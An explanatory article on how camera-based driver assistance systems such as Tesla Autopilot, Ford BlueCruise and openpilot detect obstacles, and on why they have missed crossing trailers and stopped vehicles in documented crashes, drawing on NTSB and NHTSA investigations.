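# How camera-based driver assistance systems fail: missed obstacles, misread lanes and outside manipulation

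## How a camera-based driver assistance system turns images into steering and braking

A camera-based driver assistance system steers a car and controls its speed using cameras and, in some cars, radar, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Ford put the number of Ford and Lincoln vehicles with such a system at about 2.54 million, according to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that 2.88 million Teslas had the company's most ambitious version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

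Engineers call this arrangement partial driving automation, or Level 2 on SAE International's scale of 0 to 5. SAE International is a standards body for vehicle engineers. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces the scale, a Level 1 feature supports the driver with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature supports the driver with both. SAE International's chart (2021) has the same instruction for drivers at both levels, "You must constantly supervise these support features," which applies even when their feet are off the pedals and their hands are off the wheel. At Levels 3 to 5, the automation performs the entire driving task, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A driverless taxi is Level 4 and has nobody in the driver's seat to catch an error.

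The levels describe who has which job, though they are easily misread as a ranking of skill. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ties each level to the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. A car that can drive itself across a city, including turns and traffic lights, is therefore still Level 2 if a person must supervise it. Reviewers and carmakers have started to add plus signs to the level for such cars. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, describes the Mercedes system as "Level 2++", a grade that is not on SAE's scale.

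### Four functions, separately switched

A Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car for vehicles ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, while simpler lane-keeping aids only steer slightly when the car nears a lane line.

The car usually also has forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a hazard ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Neither is part of Level 2. SAE leaves emergency braking outside its levels because the function acts only for a moment and does not provide sustained driving.

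These four functions do not always work as one. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how they fit together in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. After starting the car, the driver could switch off emergency braking and still use the Level 2 system. Collision warning stayed on regardless. Ford's manual warned that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". A crash in such a car therefore raises at least two questions, which can have different answers: why cruise control did not slow the car, and why emergency braking did not intervene.

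### The products

Three families of products come up again and again in research and crash investigations.

openpilot is open-source driver assistance software from the US company comma.ai, which sells a windshield device to run it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, gives NHTSA's estimate of 30,000 such devices. The current one, the comma four, costs $999 and brings only cameras; any radar belongs to the car. How much openpilot controls depends on the model of car. On some it handles steering and speed, on others it only centers the car in the lane and the factory cruise control does the following and braking, as the Chinese trade outlet 汽车商业评论 reported in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026).

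According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, Autopilot is the company's basic package, and its main feature, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane and maintains the distance to the car in front. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also follows a route on any type of road, including city streets. Both use cameras on the front, rear and sides of the car. Tesla once used radar too, and its decision to drop it is still disputed. According to Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, neural networks on the car's computer build a model of the surroundings from the camera images. Version 15 reached its first users on November 22, 2026.

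Ford BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that Ford has approved and mapped. The Mach-E that the NTSB examined had one forward camera, five radars (one mid-range at the front center and four short-range at the corners), a detailed road map with satellite positioning, a cabin camera pointed at the driver and a torque sensor in the steering column. NHTSA says that BlueCruise and Lane Centering Assist, the hands-on system in most of Ford's other Level 2 cars, are both based on camera and radar.

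### One frame through the chain

Suppose a car is traveling on a highway at 30 meters per second, about 67 mph, and a sedan is stopped in its lane 150 meters ahead. Driver assistance systems traditionally handle this with a modular chain, a series of separate programs that each pass a result to the next.

The camera behind the windshield takes tens of pictures a second. Each picture is only a grid of color values, so a neural network has to find the objects in it. In this step, called detection, the network produces a list of rectangles, each with a position, a size and a score for how strongly the pixels inside resemble the vehicles in the training images. Classification labels each rectangle with a type, such as car, truck or cyclist, and many networks do both in a single pass. The software then discards every rectangle whose score falls below a threshold.

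Next the software estimates how far away each remaining object is, which with one camera is harder than it sounds (the arithmetic follows below).

Single frames are noisy. A rectangle jumps by a pixel or disappears behind a wiper blade. Tracking software therefore links the rectangles from frame to frame, predicts where each object should appear next and blends the prediction with the new measurement. Trackers commonly wait until a new object has appeared in several frames before reporting it. This filters out objects that appear in only one frame, but it also delays the car's response to real ones. At 30 frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes a third of a second, in which the example car travels 10 meters.

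In a car with radar, sensor fusion matches objects detected by the camera with radar echoes to produce one estimate of what is ahead. The matching rule strongly affects how the car responds when only one sensor detects something. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's emergency braking needed high confidence from the camera and radar together, while its collision warning could go off on radar alone if the object was moving.

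Planning comes next. The software picks the vehicle that is actually in the car's own lane, sets a path, usually along the lane lines, and chooses a speed. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, a project that builds on openpilot, use a compact rule for the speed:

v* = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead)

The target speed v* is the lowest of three limits: the cruising speed, the speed at which the next curve stays comfortable, and the speed that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The curve limit is the square root of the product of the permitted sideways acceleration and the curve's radius, so 2 m/s² on a 200-meter radius gives 20 m/s. If the chain has lost the stationary sedan, there is no detected vehicle ahead to set v_lead, so that term drops out and the minimum is the cruising speed. The software registers no error, and the car continues at 30 m/s.

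In the last step, actuation, controllers convert the path and target speed into steering torque, motor power and brake pressure. This takes some time, and the next frames have arrived by the time it is done.

### Distance and time to collision from one camera

A camera records the direction from which light arrives and not how far it has traveled. To get distance from a single image, the software needs to assume something about the object. The simplest version uses similar triangles:

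Z = fH/h

Here Z is the distance, H the real height of the object in meters, h its height in the image in pixels, and f the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. With f = 1,500 pixels, a car 1.5 meters tall at 150 meters is 15 pixels high. If the rectangle's height is off by one pixel, the estimated distance becomes 161 meters (at 14 pixels) or 141 meters (at 16 pixels), an error of about 10 meters. At 50 meters the same car is 45 pixels high, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by only about 1 meter. In general, the error per pixel is roughly Z²/(fH), so it quadruples when the distance doubles.

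Precision at 150 meters matters because a car traveling at 30 m/s needs that distance to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². To stop smoothly behind the sedan, the car has to start braking while the sedan is 15 pixels high in the image.

The assumed height H can also be wrong. An SUV 1.9 meters tall at 150 meters fills 19 pixels, and software that assumes a height of 1.5 meters would place it 118 meters away. A patent document at the European Patent Office describes several alternatives to assuming a height, including an assumed vehicle width and a look-up table that converts an object's vertical position in the image into distance. The table works only if the road is flat and the camera does not pitch. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, shows how the imaging geometry limits the accuracy of both distance and closing speed. A neural network that outputs distance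 directly can use more cues, such as shadows and the layout of the road, but it still has to work from an image of the car that is only 15 pixels tall.

There is a way around the unknown height if the question is *when* and not *how far*. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Since h = fH/Z, the image grows as the gap shrinks, and both f and H cancel out:

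time to collision = h / (rate of growth of h)

If an object's image grows by a factor s between two frames taken Δt apart, and the closing speed is constant, the time left before collision at the second frame is Δt/(s − 1). Dagan, Mano and colleagues built a warning system on this idea in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, computing the time directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

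In the example, the sedan's image grows from 15 to 18.75 pixels in one second, a factor of 1.25, which leaves 1/0.25 = 4 seconds until impact. This matches the actual time needed to cover the remaining 120 meters at 30 m/s. This estimate is also sensitive to pixel errors. If the second measurement is off by up to one pixel, the result can be anywhere between 3.2 and 5.5 seconds. Over a tenth of a second, the image grows by just 0.3 pixels, so the software must either measure fractions of a pixel or wait for more growth.

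### What each sensor measures well

Cameras are good for determining an object's direction and identifying what it is. They pick up lane lines, brake lights, the text on signs and the difference between a truck and a bridge. They are poor at measuring distance and worse at measuring speed, and they need light and clean glass.

Radar's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite of a camera's. It sends out radio waves, then measures distance from the time the echo takes to return and closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Darkness doesn't affect it, and fog affects it very little. But typical car radar separates directions poorly and gives little idea of shape, so a stopped car and a metal sign beside the road can produce much the same echo, and both approach at exactly the same speed as the road.

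Lidar scans the scene with laser pulses and times their return to produce a precise three-dimensional set of points, by day or night. It does not detect color, most units do not measure speed directly, and fog, spray and dust scatter the beam. It also adds cost, and the Tesla, Ford and comma.ai systems above do not use it.

As early as 2000, Hofmann, Rieder and Dickmanns's *EMS-Vision* presented a cruise control that combined camera and radar, and justified the combination by the shortcomings of each sensor alone. A system that combines them still needs a way to handle disagreements between the two.

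Whatever sensors it uses, the system can make two kinds of detection error. In a missed detection, it fails to report a real obstacle or gives it a confidence score too low to trigger a response. In a false detection, it reports an obstacle that isn't there, which can lead to phantom braking, when the car brakes hard on an empty road. Raising the detection threshold makes the car brake less often for shadows and bridges, but more real obstacles fall below the threshold. Better sensors and networks can reduce both errors, while changing the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Designers can set a different threshold for each function. Collision warning can act with less certainty than emergency braking because a needless beep does less harm than needless hard braking on a busy highway.

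### From video straight to a path

Many newer systems replace much of the modular chain with a single learned model. An end-to-end model takes in video and outputs a path or a control command. It uses no hand-written rules in between and doesn't have to produce a list of objects.

openpilot is the best-documented case. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how comma.ai built it. One network condenses the images from two road cameras, a wide one and a narrow one. A second, smaller network reads the last two seconds of that condensed video and outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. The software also estimates lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on the screen. They play no part in the steering.

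Training such a model only on recordings of human drivers is not enough. Small steering errors add up until the car is somewhere no driver in the recordings was, and the model has no example of how to get back. In a simulator, the version that Goff and colleagues trained only on recordings settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 tests. Versions trained in simulation, where they learned from their own mistakes, did so in all 24, although they matched the recorded human paths slightly less well. One of the simulators used for training was a neural network called a "world model", which generates the next video frame from the previous frames and the car's motion.

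Speed control has been slower to move to the learned model. In the 2025 version, a conventional cruise control set openpilot's speed from the detected lead vehicle and radar. By the 2026 release that comma.ai describes in *openpilot 0.11*, drivers could let the learned model choose the speed in an "Experimental mode", and the company kept the lead-vehicle estimate as a fallback. Gao and colleagues measured how much their own adaptation of openpilot depended on that estimate. About 15 of 433 simulated drives ended in an at-fault front collision with the lead-vehicle limit in place, compared with 76 without it. They had deliberately not trained their model to slow down, so the result can't be used to judge learned speed control in general, but it shows how much the safety of a nominally end-to-end system can depend on one conventional component.

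Tesla has moved further with Version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the release upgrades an end-to-end driving network and adds a new image-processing front end, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos and also uses in its robotaxis and humanoid robot. Tesla advertises a 25-fold drop in critical driver interventions, but Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that the company gives no baseline for the figure. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), by Xiaomi's engineers, describes an end-to-end model that predicts trajectories and trains in a learned simulator. BlueCruise, as the NTSB and NHTSA document it, still fits the modular pattern, with sensors detecting and classifying objects, cruise control handling the speed and lane centering handling the steering.

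The design affects what investigators can learn after a failure. With a modular chain, an investigator who has the data can check whether the stopped sedan was on the list of objects, and at what distance and with what score. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so a missed detection would show up only as a planned path that runs through the car ahead.

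## When a truck or other obstacle is taken for background

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on, and the car did not slow down. It was the first known death in a Model S running on Autopilot, according to *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (Shepardson, 2016). Two federal investigations documented in unusual detail how the system missed the truck.

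### The Williston crash

The highway has two lanes in each direction, a wide median and a speed limit of 65 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Tesla was heading east at 74 mph, the speed Brown had set just under two minutes earlier, when an oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes. The lower edge of the trailer was just above the car's hood but below the tops of its headrests, so the front of the car passed underneath and the trailer sheared off the roof. The car lost so little speed that its airbags did not inflate until it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

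There was enough time to react. The road was dry and straight, and it sloped gently down from a crest 1,132 feet before the intersection. A car at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, the most time the two drivers could have had to see each other. According to the reconstruction in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the truck was in view for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car travels about 230 meters in that time, and it needs about 180 meters to stop with gentle braking (3 m/s²) or less than 80 meters with hard braking (7 m/s²). However, the truck was in the car's lane for only part of those seven seconds.

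Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated. Cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds. The NTSB found no sign in the car's log that the system had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The only camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody could check how the trailer had looked on camera during the approach.

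The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods. The NTSB did not include the missed detection in the probable cause, and it discussed collision warning and emergency braking under factors that did not affect the crash, since Tesla had not designed them for crossing traffic. This makes sense for a car whose driver has to watch the road, but it does not explain why neither the camera nor the radar detected a truck more than 70 feet long.

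### White paint, radar or design

Tesla's explanation was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". *White Trailer Proved Invisible to Tesla's Autonomous System* (Berg, 2016) quotes this from a company blog post. A longer extract in Traffic Technology Today also mentions the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road.

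The NTSB's evidence counts against glare, because the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck said glare was not a problem. But contrast could still have been low, since the sun would have lit up the white side of the trailer and a bright sky behind it could have made its edges hard to find. Without the pictures, this part of Tesla's explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out.

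Another crash gives some support to the ride-height explanation. Fortune (2016) compared the Williston crash with a low-speed collision in Utah, in which an empty Model S using Tesla's Summon feature pulled forward into the overhanging tail of a trailer. The trailer hit the windshield in that crash too.

A white trailer should still reflect radar. When someone asked Elon Musk on Twitter why the radar had not detected it, he replied that the radar filters out anything resembling a sign above the road, so that the car does not brake needlessly. Four weeks later, Shepardson reports, Tesla staff told Senate aides they were considering two theories, either that the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer or that the radar had detected it and the software had discounted the echo, as it does with bridges. The cameras missed the truck under both theories, according to *Tesla looking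 at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016).

Software could plausibly mistake a crossing trailer for a bridge. When a truck drives straight across the road, its own motion carries it almost neither toward nor away from the radar, so the trailer approaches at the car's speed, as a bridge does. Typical car radar also measures direction poorly, so it gives little help in telling whether an echo comes from windshield height or from five meters up. The log contains no detection, which fits both of Tesla's theories, and neither investigation established which was correct.

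NHTSA's explanation rests on what the sensors were designed to detect, not on the light or a discarded radar echo. The camera's processing chip, Mobileye's EyeQ3, relied on a large dataset of images of vehicles from behind to decide what was a target. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and automatic braking required both sensors to agree.

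Tesla was not unusual in this. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none said it had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic in any model through 2016. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided a crash in most rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. By 2011, an industry project had found that braking systems usually recognized a crossing target "very late or not at all", and had warned that making them respond could increase false activations. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect.

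The design is the best-supported of the three explanations, but it isn't quite complete. According to the NTSB, Tesla's cruise control could brake for an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. This rule seems meant for cases like a trailer across the road. Since the car did not brake, at least one sensor must have failed to register the trailer even as an unclassified object, and that failure could still have come from low contrast or a discarded radar echo.

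### Delray Beach: the same crash in the dark

Almost three years later, on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was a newer design with radar and eight cameras, three of them facing forward. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car was traveling at 69 mph when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor the driver braked. The trailer sheared off the roof, and the driver died.

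The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., before sunrise, and the trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge, so this kind of failure can occur without a white trailer against a bright sky. Although darkness causes its own problems for a camera, the two crashes had other things in common. In both, a high trailer crossed from the side, and the emergency braking was designed for rear-end crashes and required agreement between the camera and radar. Both roads also had cross traffic. Tesla's manual excluded such roads, but its software still allowed drivers to use the system on them.

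The Williston log contained no detection at all, whereas in Delray Beach, Tesla told the NTSB, the vision system "did not consistently detect and track" the truck, and its output never matched the radar data. This wording suggests that the newer system detected the truck in some frames but lost it in later processing steps.

A detector can find a trailer in most frames and still be part of a system that almost never reports it. Suppose a tracker reports a new object only after detecting it in ten frames in a row. If the back of a sedan scores above the threshold in 99% of frames, it passes this test about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the side of a trailer scores above the threshold in 60% of frames, it passes 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This calculation treats frames as independent, which real frames are not, and Tesla's rule may well be less strict.

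Crossing traffic also leaves little time to brake. The truck was 68.4 feet long, and the car hit it just behind the middle of the trailer. At a steady 11 mph, the front of the truck would have reached the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 80 meters away. Hard braking from 69 mph takes about 68 meters. A system that reacts only once the truck is in the car's path therefore has about 0.4 seconds to start braking, and the tracker in the example above would use up most of that. To react earlier, the software has to predict that a truck approaching from the side won't stop, so it will sometimes brake for a truck that was about to stop.

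Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that the failure persisted despite new cameras and almost three years of development. Tesla had not claimed to have fixed it. After the second crash, the company told the NTSB that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic.

### Overturned trucks

A truck lying on its side can also present an unfamiliar view. At 6:35 a.m. on June 1, 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan, and nine minutes later a Tesla drove into its cargo area. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the Tesla's driver told police that he had been using Autopilot at 110 km/h and had expected it to slow down for any obstacle. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (2020) describes a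 traffic video in which the truck driver stands 25 to 30 meters behind his vehicle to warn traffic. Smoke comes off the Tesla's tires as it reaches him, about one second before the impact. Neither driver was seriously hurt.

This case is much weaker evidence than the two Florida crashes. The only evidence that Autopilot was on is the driver's statement, and the police had not determined the cause when the reports appeared. Tesla owners quoted in the press suggested that the truck's odd shape, its white paint or the sun was to blame. An expert said that the braking function worked only for moving vehicles, which would make this a case of the stopped-vehicle problem in the next section. The truck's shape alone does not easily explain the crash, because the truck driver had to jump out of the way, and any ordinary detector is designed to recognize pedestrians.

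Steven Hendrickson died in a similar crash in Fontana, California, in May 2021, according to a transcript on VoiceTube of a Wall Street Journal video. He was driving with Autopilot on at about 2:30 a.m. when his Model 3 hit an overturned semi-truck.

### How "nothing recognized" becomes free road

A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes. To train it, people draw rectangles around the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in a large number of images, and everything outside the rectangles counts as one more class, background. For each region of a new image, the network then computes a raw score z for every class. A common way to turn these into probabilities is:

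p(class) = e^z(class) / sum of e^z over all classes

These probabilities always add up to one, and there is no class for unrecognized solid objects. Suppose the back of a truck gets a raw score of 4 for truck and 1 for background, with the other classes negligible. The software then gives it a 95% probability of being a truck. If the side of a trailer gets 1 for truck and 2 for background, the probability is 27%. With a threshold of 50%, the software keeps the first truck and discards the second.

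The side of a trailer is a large, flat surface with wheels far apart and no license plate, rear window or pair of tail lights, so it has few of the features that a network trained on the backs of vehicles has learned to detect. An overturned truck shows its roof or underside, and a mattress on the road isn't in any of the categories the network is trained to recognize. If objects like these appear in the training images without a rectangle marking them, training pushes the network to score them as background.

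Later processing steps make the error worse because the planner receives only a list of objects. The list can be empty because the road is clear or because the detector has failed, and the car stays at its cruising speed either way, as it did with the lost sedan in the previous section.

Other parts of the software offer limited protection when the detector misses an obstacle. Some systems also label which pixels in the image are road, but this may not reveal a trailer with road visible beneath it. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet above the ground, and the asphalt continued underneath. Software can calculate time to collision from the growth of an object's image without knowing what the object is, but it needs an outline to measure, which the detector usually provides.

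Adding the missing kinds of objects to the training data works well for trailer sides, because there are plenty of trailers to photograph. It works less well for things that fall off trucks, because they vary so widely and most are rare. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more of them but also cause more phantom braking. An end-to-end model doesn't rely on predefined object classes, so it can in principle learn to slow down for an unfamiliar shape, but it still needs examples of drivers slowing down for something similar.

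### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network predicts which parts of the space around the car are filled, without having to name what fills them. The software divides this space into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, and the network combines the images from all the cameras to estimate the probability that each box contains something solid. The planner then avoids paths that run through filled boxes. Developers can get the correct answers for training from lidar on test cars, or by reconstructing a scene from many frames of video, so nobody has to decide whether an object is a truck.

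The Delray Beach trailer would fill boxes from 1.1 meters above the road upward. A car 1.4 meters tall could not fit under it, even though the boxes at road level are empty. A bridge fills boxes only from about five meters up, so the car can pass underneath. If the network gets the heights right, it can tell a trailer from a bridge, which Tesla's radar software may have failed to do in Williston.

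It is hard to tell which distant boxes are occupied. A grid 100 meters long, 40 meters wide and 4 meters high has 128,000 boxes if each is half a meter across. Halving the length of each box's sides multiplies the number of boxes by eight, so designers have to compromise between range and detail. A thin barrier fills only a small part of a half-meter box. An occupancy network that relies on cameras also has to estimate distance from images. In the single-camera example in the previous section, a one-pixel error changed the estimated distance of a car 150 meters away by about 10 meters, or 20 boxes. Using several frames or cameras can reduce the error, but the network still has no independent measurement of distance.

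It is also still a learned model with a threshold, so an object unlike anything in its training data can get a low probability of being solid, just as it can get a low probability of being a truck. Spray and plastic bags also fill space, and if the system hasn't identified them, it is harder to determine that the car can safely drive through them. Identifying objects also helps predict their movement. The boxes in the car's lane at Delray Beach were empty until less than three seconds before the crash. To brake earlier, the system would have needed to predict where the filled boxes were going, and a truck, a pedestrian and a parked car move very differently.

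### Gates, posts and parked cars

Tesla added an occupancy network to Actually Smart Summon while NHTSA was investigating crashes involving the feature. Actually Smart Summon, a Level 2 system, lets an owner use a phone app to call the car across a parking lot. The investigation began with four crashes in which cars had failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025). NHTSA had also received 12 complaints about similar crashes with the feature's predecessor.

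NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among an estimated 2.585 million cars by the time it closed its Actually Smart Summon case in April 2026. *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (NHTSA, 2026) reports no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighboring parked cars and short bollards.

Gates and bollards can be considered unlisted or unusual objects, but parked cars can't, since a car is about the most common object in any driving dataset. NHTSA's description suggests a different problem in many of these cases. The car typically hit the obstacle early in a session, for example while reversing close to it, and the app did not show the user everything around the car. In two other crashes, snow had partly or fully covered the forward cameras.

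Tesla sent out six software updates. Four, in January 2025, dealt with blocked cameras. The fifth, on February 6, followed an incident in which a car failed to yield to a gate arm at a garage exit. It upgraded the feature's perception with what NHTSA calls a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network". The sixth, on November 20, combined this network with object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA does not give crash rates before and after each update, so it is impossible to say how much either network helped.

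The regulator closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. A fraction of 1% of the millions of sessions had led to an incident. If there were two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600.

This record is weak evidence of how well cameras detect obstacles on a highway. Missing a post at parking speed usually damages no more than a bumper, and distance is easiest to estimate when parking. With the camera from the earlier example, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to a car five meters away by only about one centimeter.

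## Stopped vehicles at highway speed, and the risk of braking for nothing

At 70 mph a car covers 31 meters every second, so its driver assistance system has to recognize obstacles from much farther away than in a parking lot. At this speed, these systems have repeatedly missed ordinary cars standing still in the lane. Carmakers know about this weakness and deliberately accept part of it, because a system that brakes for everything that might be a stopped car also brakes for signs, bridges and shadows.

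### Why a stopped car is harder than a moving one

The software has much less time to react to a stopped car than to a slower-moving one. When a car at 70 mph comes up behind another at 60 mph, the gap closes at 4.5 meters per second. From 150 meters away, the software has more than half a minute to recognize the vehicle and slow down gently. If the other car is stationary, the software has 4.8 seconds from the same distance.

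The vehicle at 60 mph stands out on radar because nothing fixed to the ground closes at only 4.5 m/s, while a stopped car approaches at almost the same speed as the signs and bridges around it. For a car traveling at 70 mph, a sign 100 meters ahead and five meters to the side approaches just 0.04 m/s more slowly than a stopped car straight ahead, a difference too small for typical car radar to use. Direction does not help much either. A radar that can only separate objects at least four degrees apart (an illustrative figure) cannot distinguish two objects 150 meters away unless they are about ten meters apart, or nearly three lanes. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected, because radar produces so many false detections of fixed objects.

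The system then has to confirm that the echo comes from a car, using a camera image of it perhaps 15 pixels tall. It also has to work out which lane the car is in. On a curve with a radius of 1,750 meters, which is gentle even for a highway, the lane 150 meters ahead is 6.4 meters to the side of where the driver's car is pointing, almost two lane widths. Software that misjudges the curve can brake for a car parked on the shoulder or ignore one in its own lane. When the car ahead is moving, the software has several seconds to track which lane it follows.

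Other traffic can hide a stopped vehicle until little time is left to brake. Suppose two cars are traveling at 70 mph, two seconds apart, and the front car swerves around a stopped vehicle one second before it would have hit it. Test engineers call this a cut-out. The second car is then three seconds, or 94 meters, from the stopped vehicle. Braking hard, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity (0.8 g), it needs 62 meters to stop, which leaves about one second to detect the vehicle, track it and decide to brake. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² would take 163 meters, which is too far. Cruise control may even accelerate at first if the car was traveling below the set speed, because it no longer has a vehicle to follow.

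### Ford's speed cut-off

Ford dealt with this uncertainty by switching off the response at high speed. According to the NTSB, when a 2022 Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. NHTSA gives the limit as 62 mph, and neither agency explains the difference. Since 62 mph is about 100 km/h, the difference could come from rounding or converting units, but that is a guess. It matters to someone cruising at 63 or 64 mph, but does not affect the analysis of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in which the cars were traveling at over 70 mph.

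"Stationary" here covers only vehicles that the sensors have never detected as moving. The cut-off applies to a car that was already stopped when it came into range, but not to one that brakes to a stop while the Mach-E is following it.

Ford told the NTSB it was worried that the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic. At higher speeds the software has to decide from farther away, and Ford said that at those distances "there is a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". The company believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry.

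The cut-off does not apply to collision warning and emergency braking. According to the owner's manual, both work for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. Ford's representatives told the NTSB, however, that they would not expect current camera-and-radar braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to respond at high speed, at night and with other vehicles maneuvering nearby. Other carmakers seem to have similar difficulties. According to NHTSA's *The Briefing Room*, the US government postponed its emergency braking mandate by two years to give carmakers time to refine performance at high speed and in low light.

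So at 70 mph on a dark highway, cruise control by design does not respond to a stopped car, and emergency braking may well miss it too. BlueCruise still allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and hands-on driving at up to 113 mph. The manual warns about cruise control in general terms but does not mention the cut-off.

This seems to have surprised many drivers. NHTSA began investigating in April 2024, after two fatal crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford's Level 2 vehicles, including models without BlueCruise. In six of the crashes, the car ran into a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Four of the six, including both fatal crashes, involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and the other two involved Fords with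 the hands-on system.

Among the other reports, NHTSA found a trend of complaints that cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Drivers often said this was unexpected and that they had to brake hard themselves, or that emergency braking had intervened. So emergency braking intervenes in some of these failures, although NHTSA does not say how many.

### Two seconds of sensor data from Philadelphia

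The better documented of the two fatal crashes happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two stopped cars. Moments later, a Mach-E that had been behind the Genesis, driving in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing near the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

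The Ford's BlueCruise module saved data from the last two seconds, with five readings per second. The NTSB published what the combined camera and radar system had recorded about the vehicle ahead:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to vehicle | Sideways position | Type | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 m | 4.65 m right | moving | 0 |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 m | 5.05 m right | moving | 0 |
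| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | no vehicle | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 m | 0.45 m left | stationary | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 m | 0.75 m left | stationary | 0 |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | 0.95 m left | stationary | 0 |

The vehicle in the first two readings was probably the Genesis. The module had calculated a time to collision of 7.3 seconds at a distance of 71 meters, which gives a closing speed of 9.7 m/s, so the vehicle was traveling at about 49 mph. It was already in the center lane. The Elantra was closer, then about 64 meters ahead of the Ford, but it does not appear in the record. The module saves data on only one lead vehicle, so the first two readings do not prove that the sensors had missed the Elantra.

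In the next six readings, from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system reported no vehicle within 150 meters, while the distance to the Elantra shrank from about 51 to 19 meters. The system first reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 meters. Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5, but the level stayed at 0. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators could not determine whether it reached the driver.

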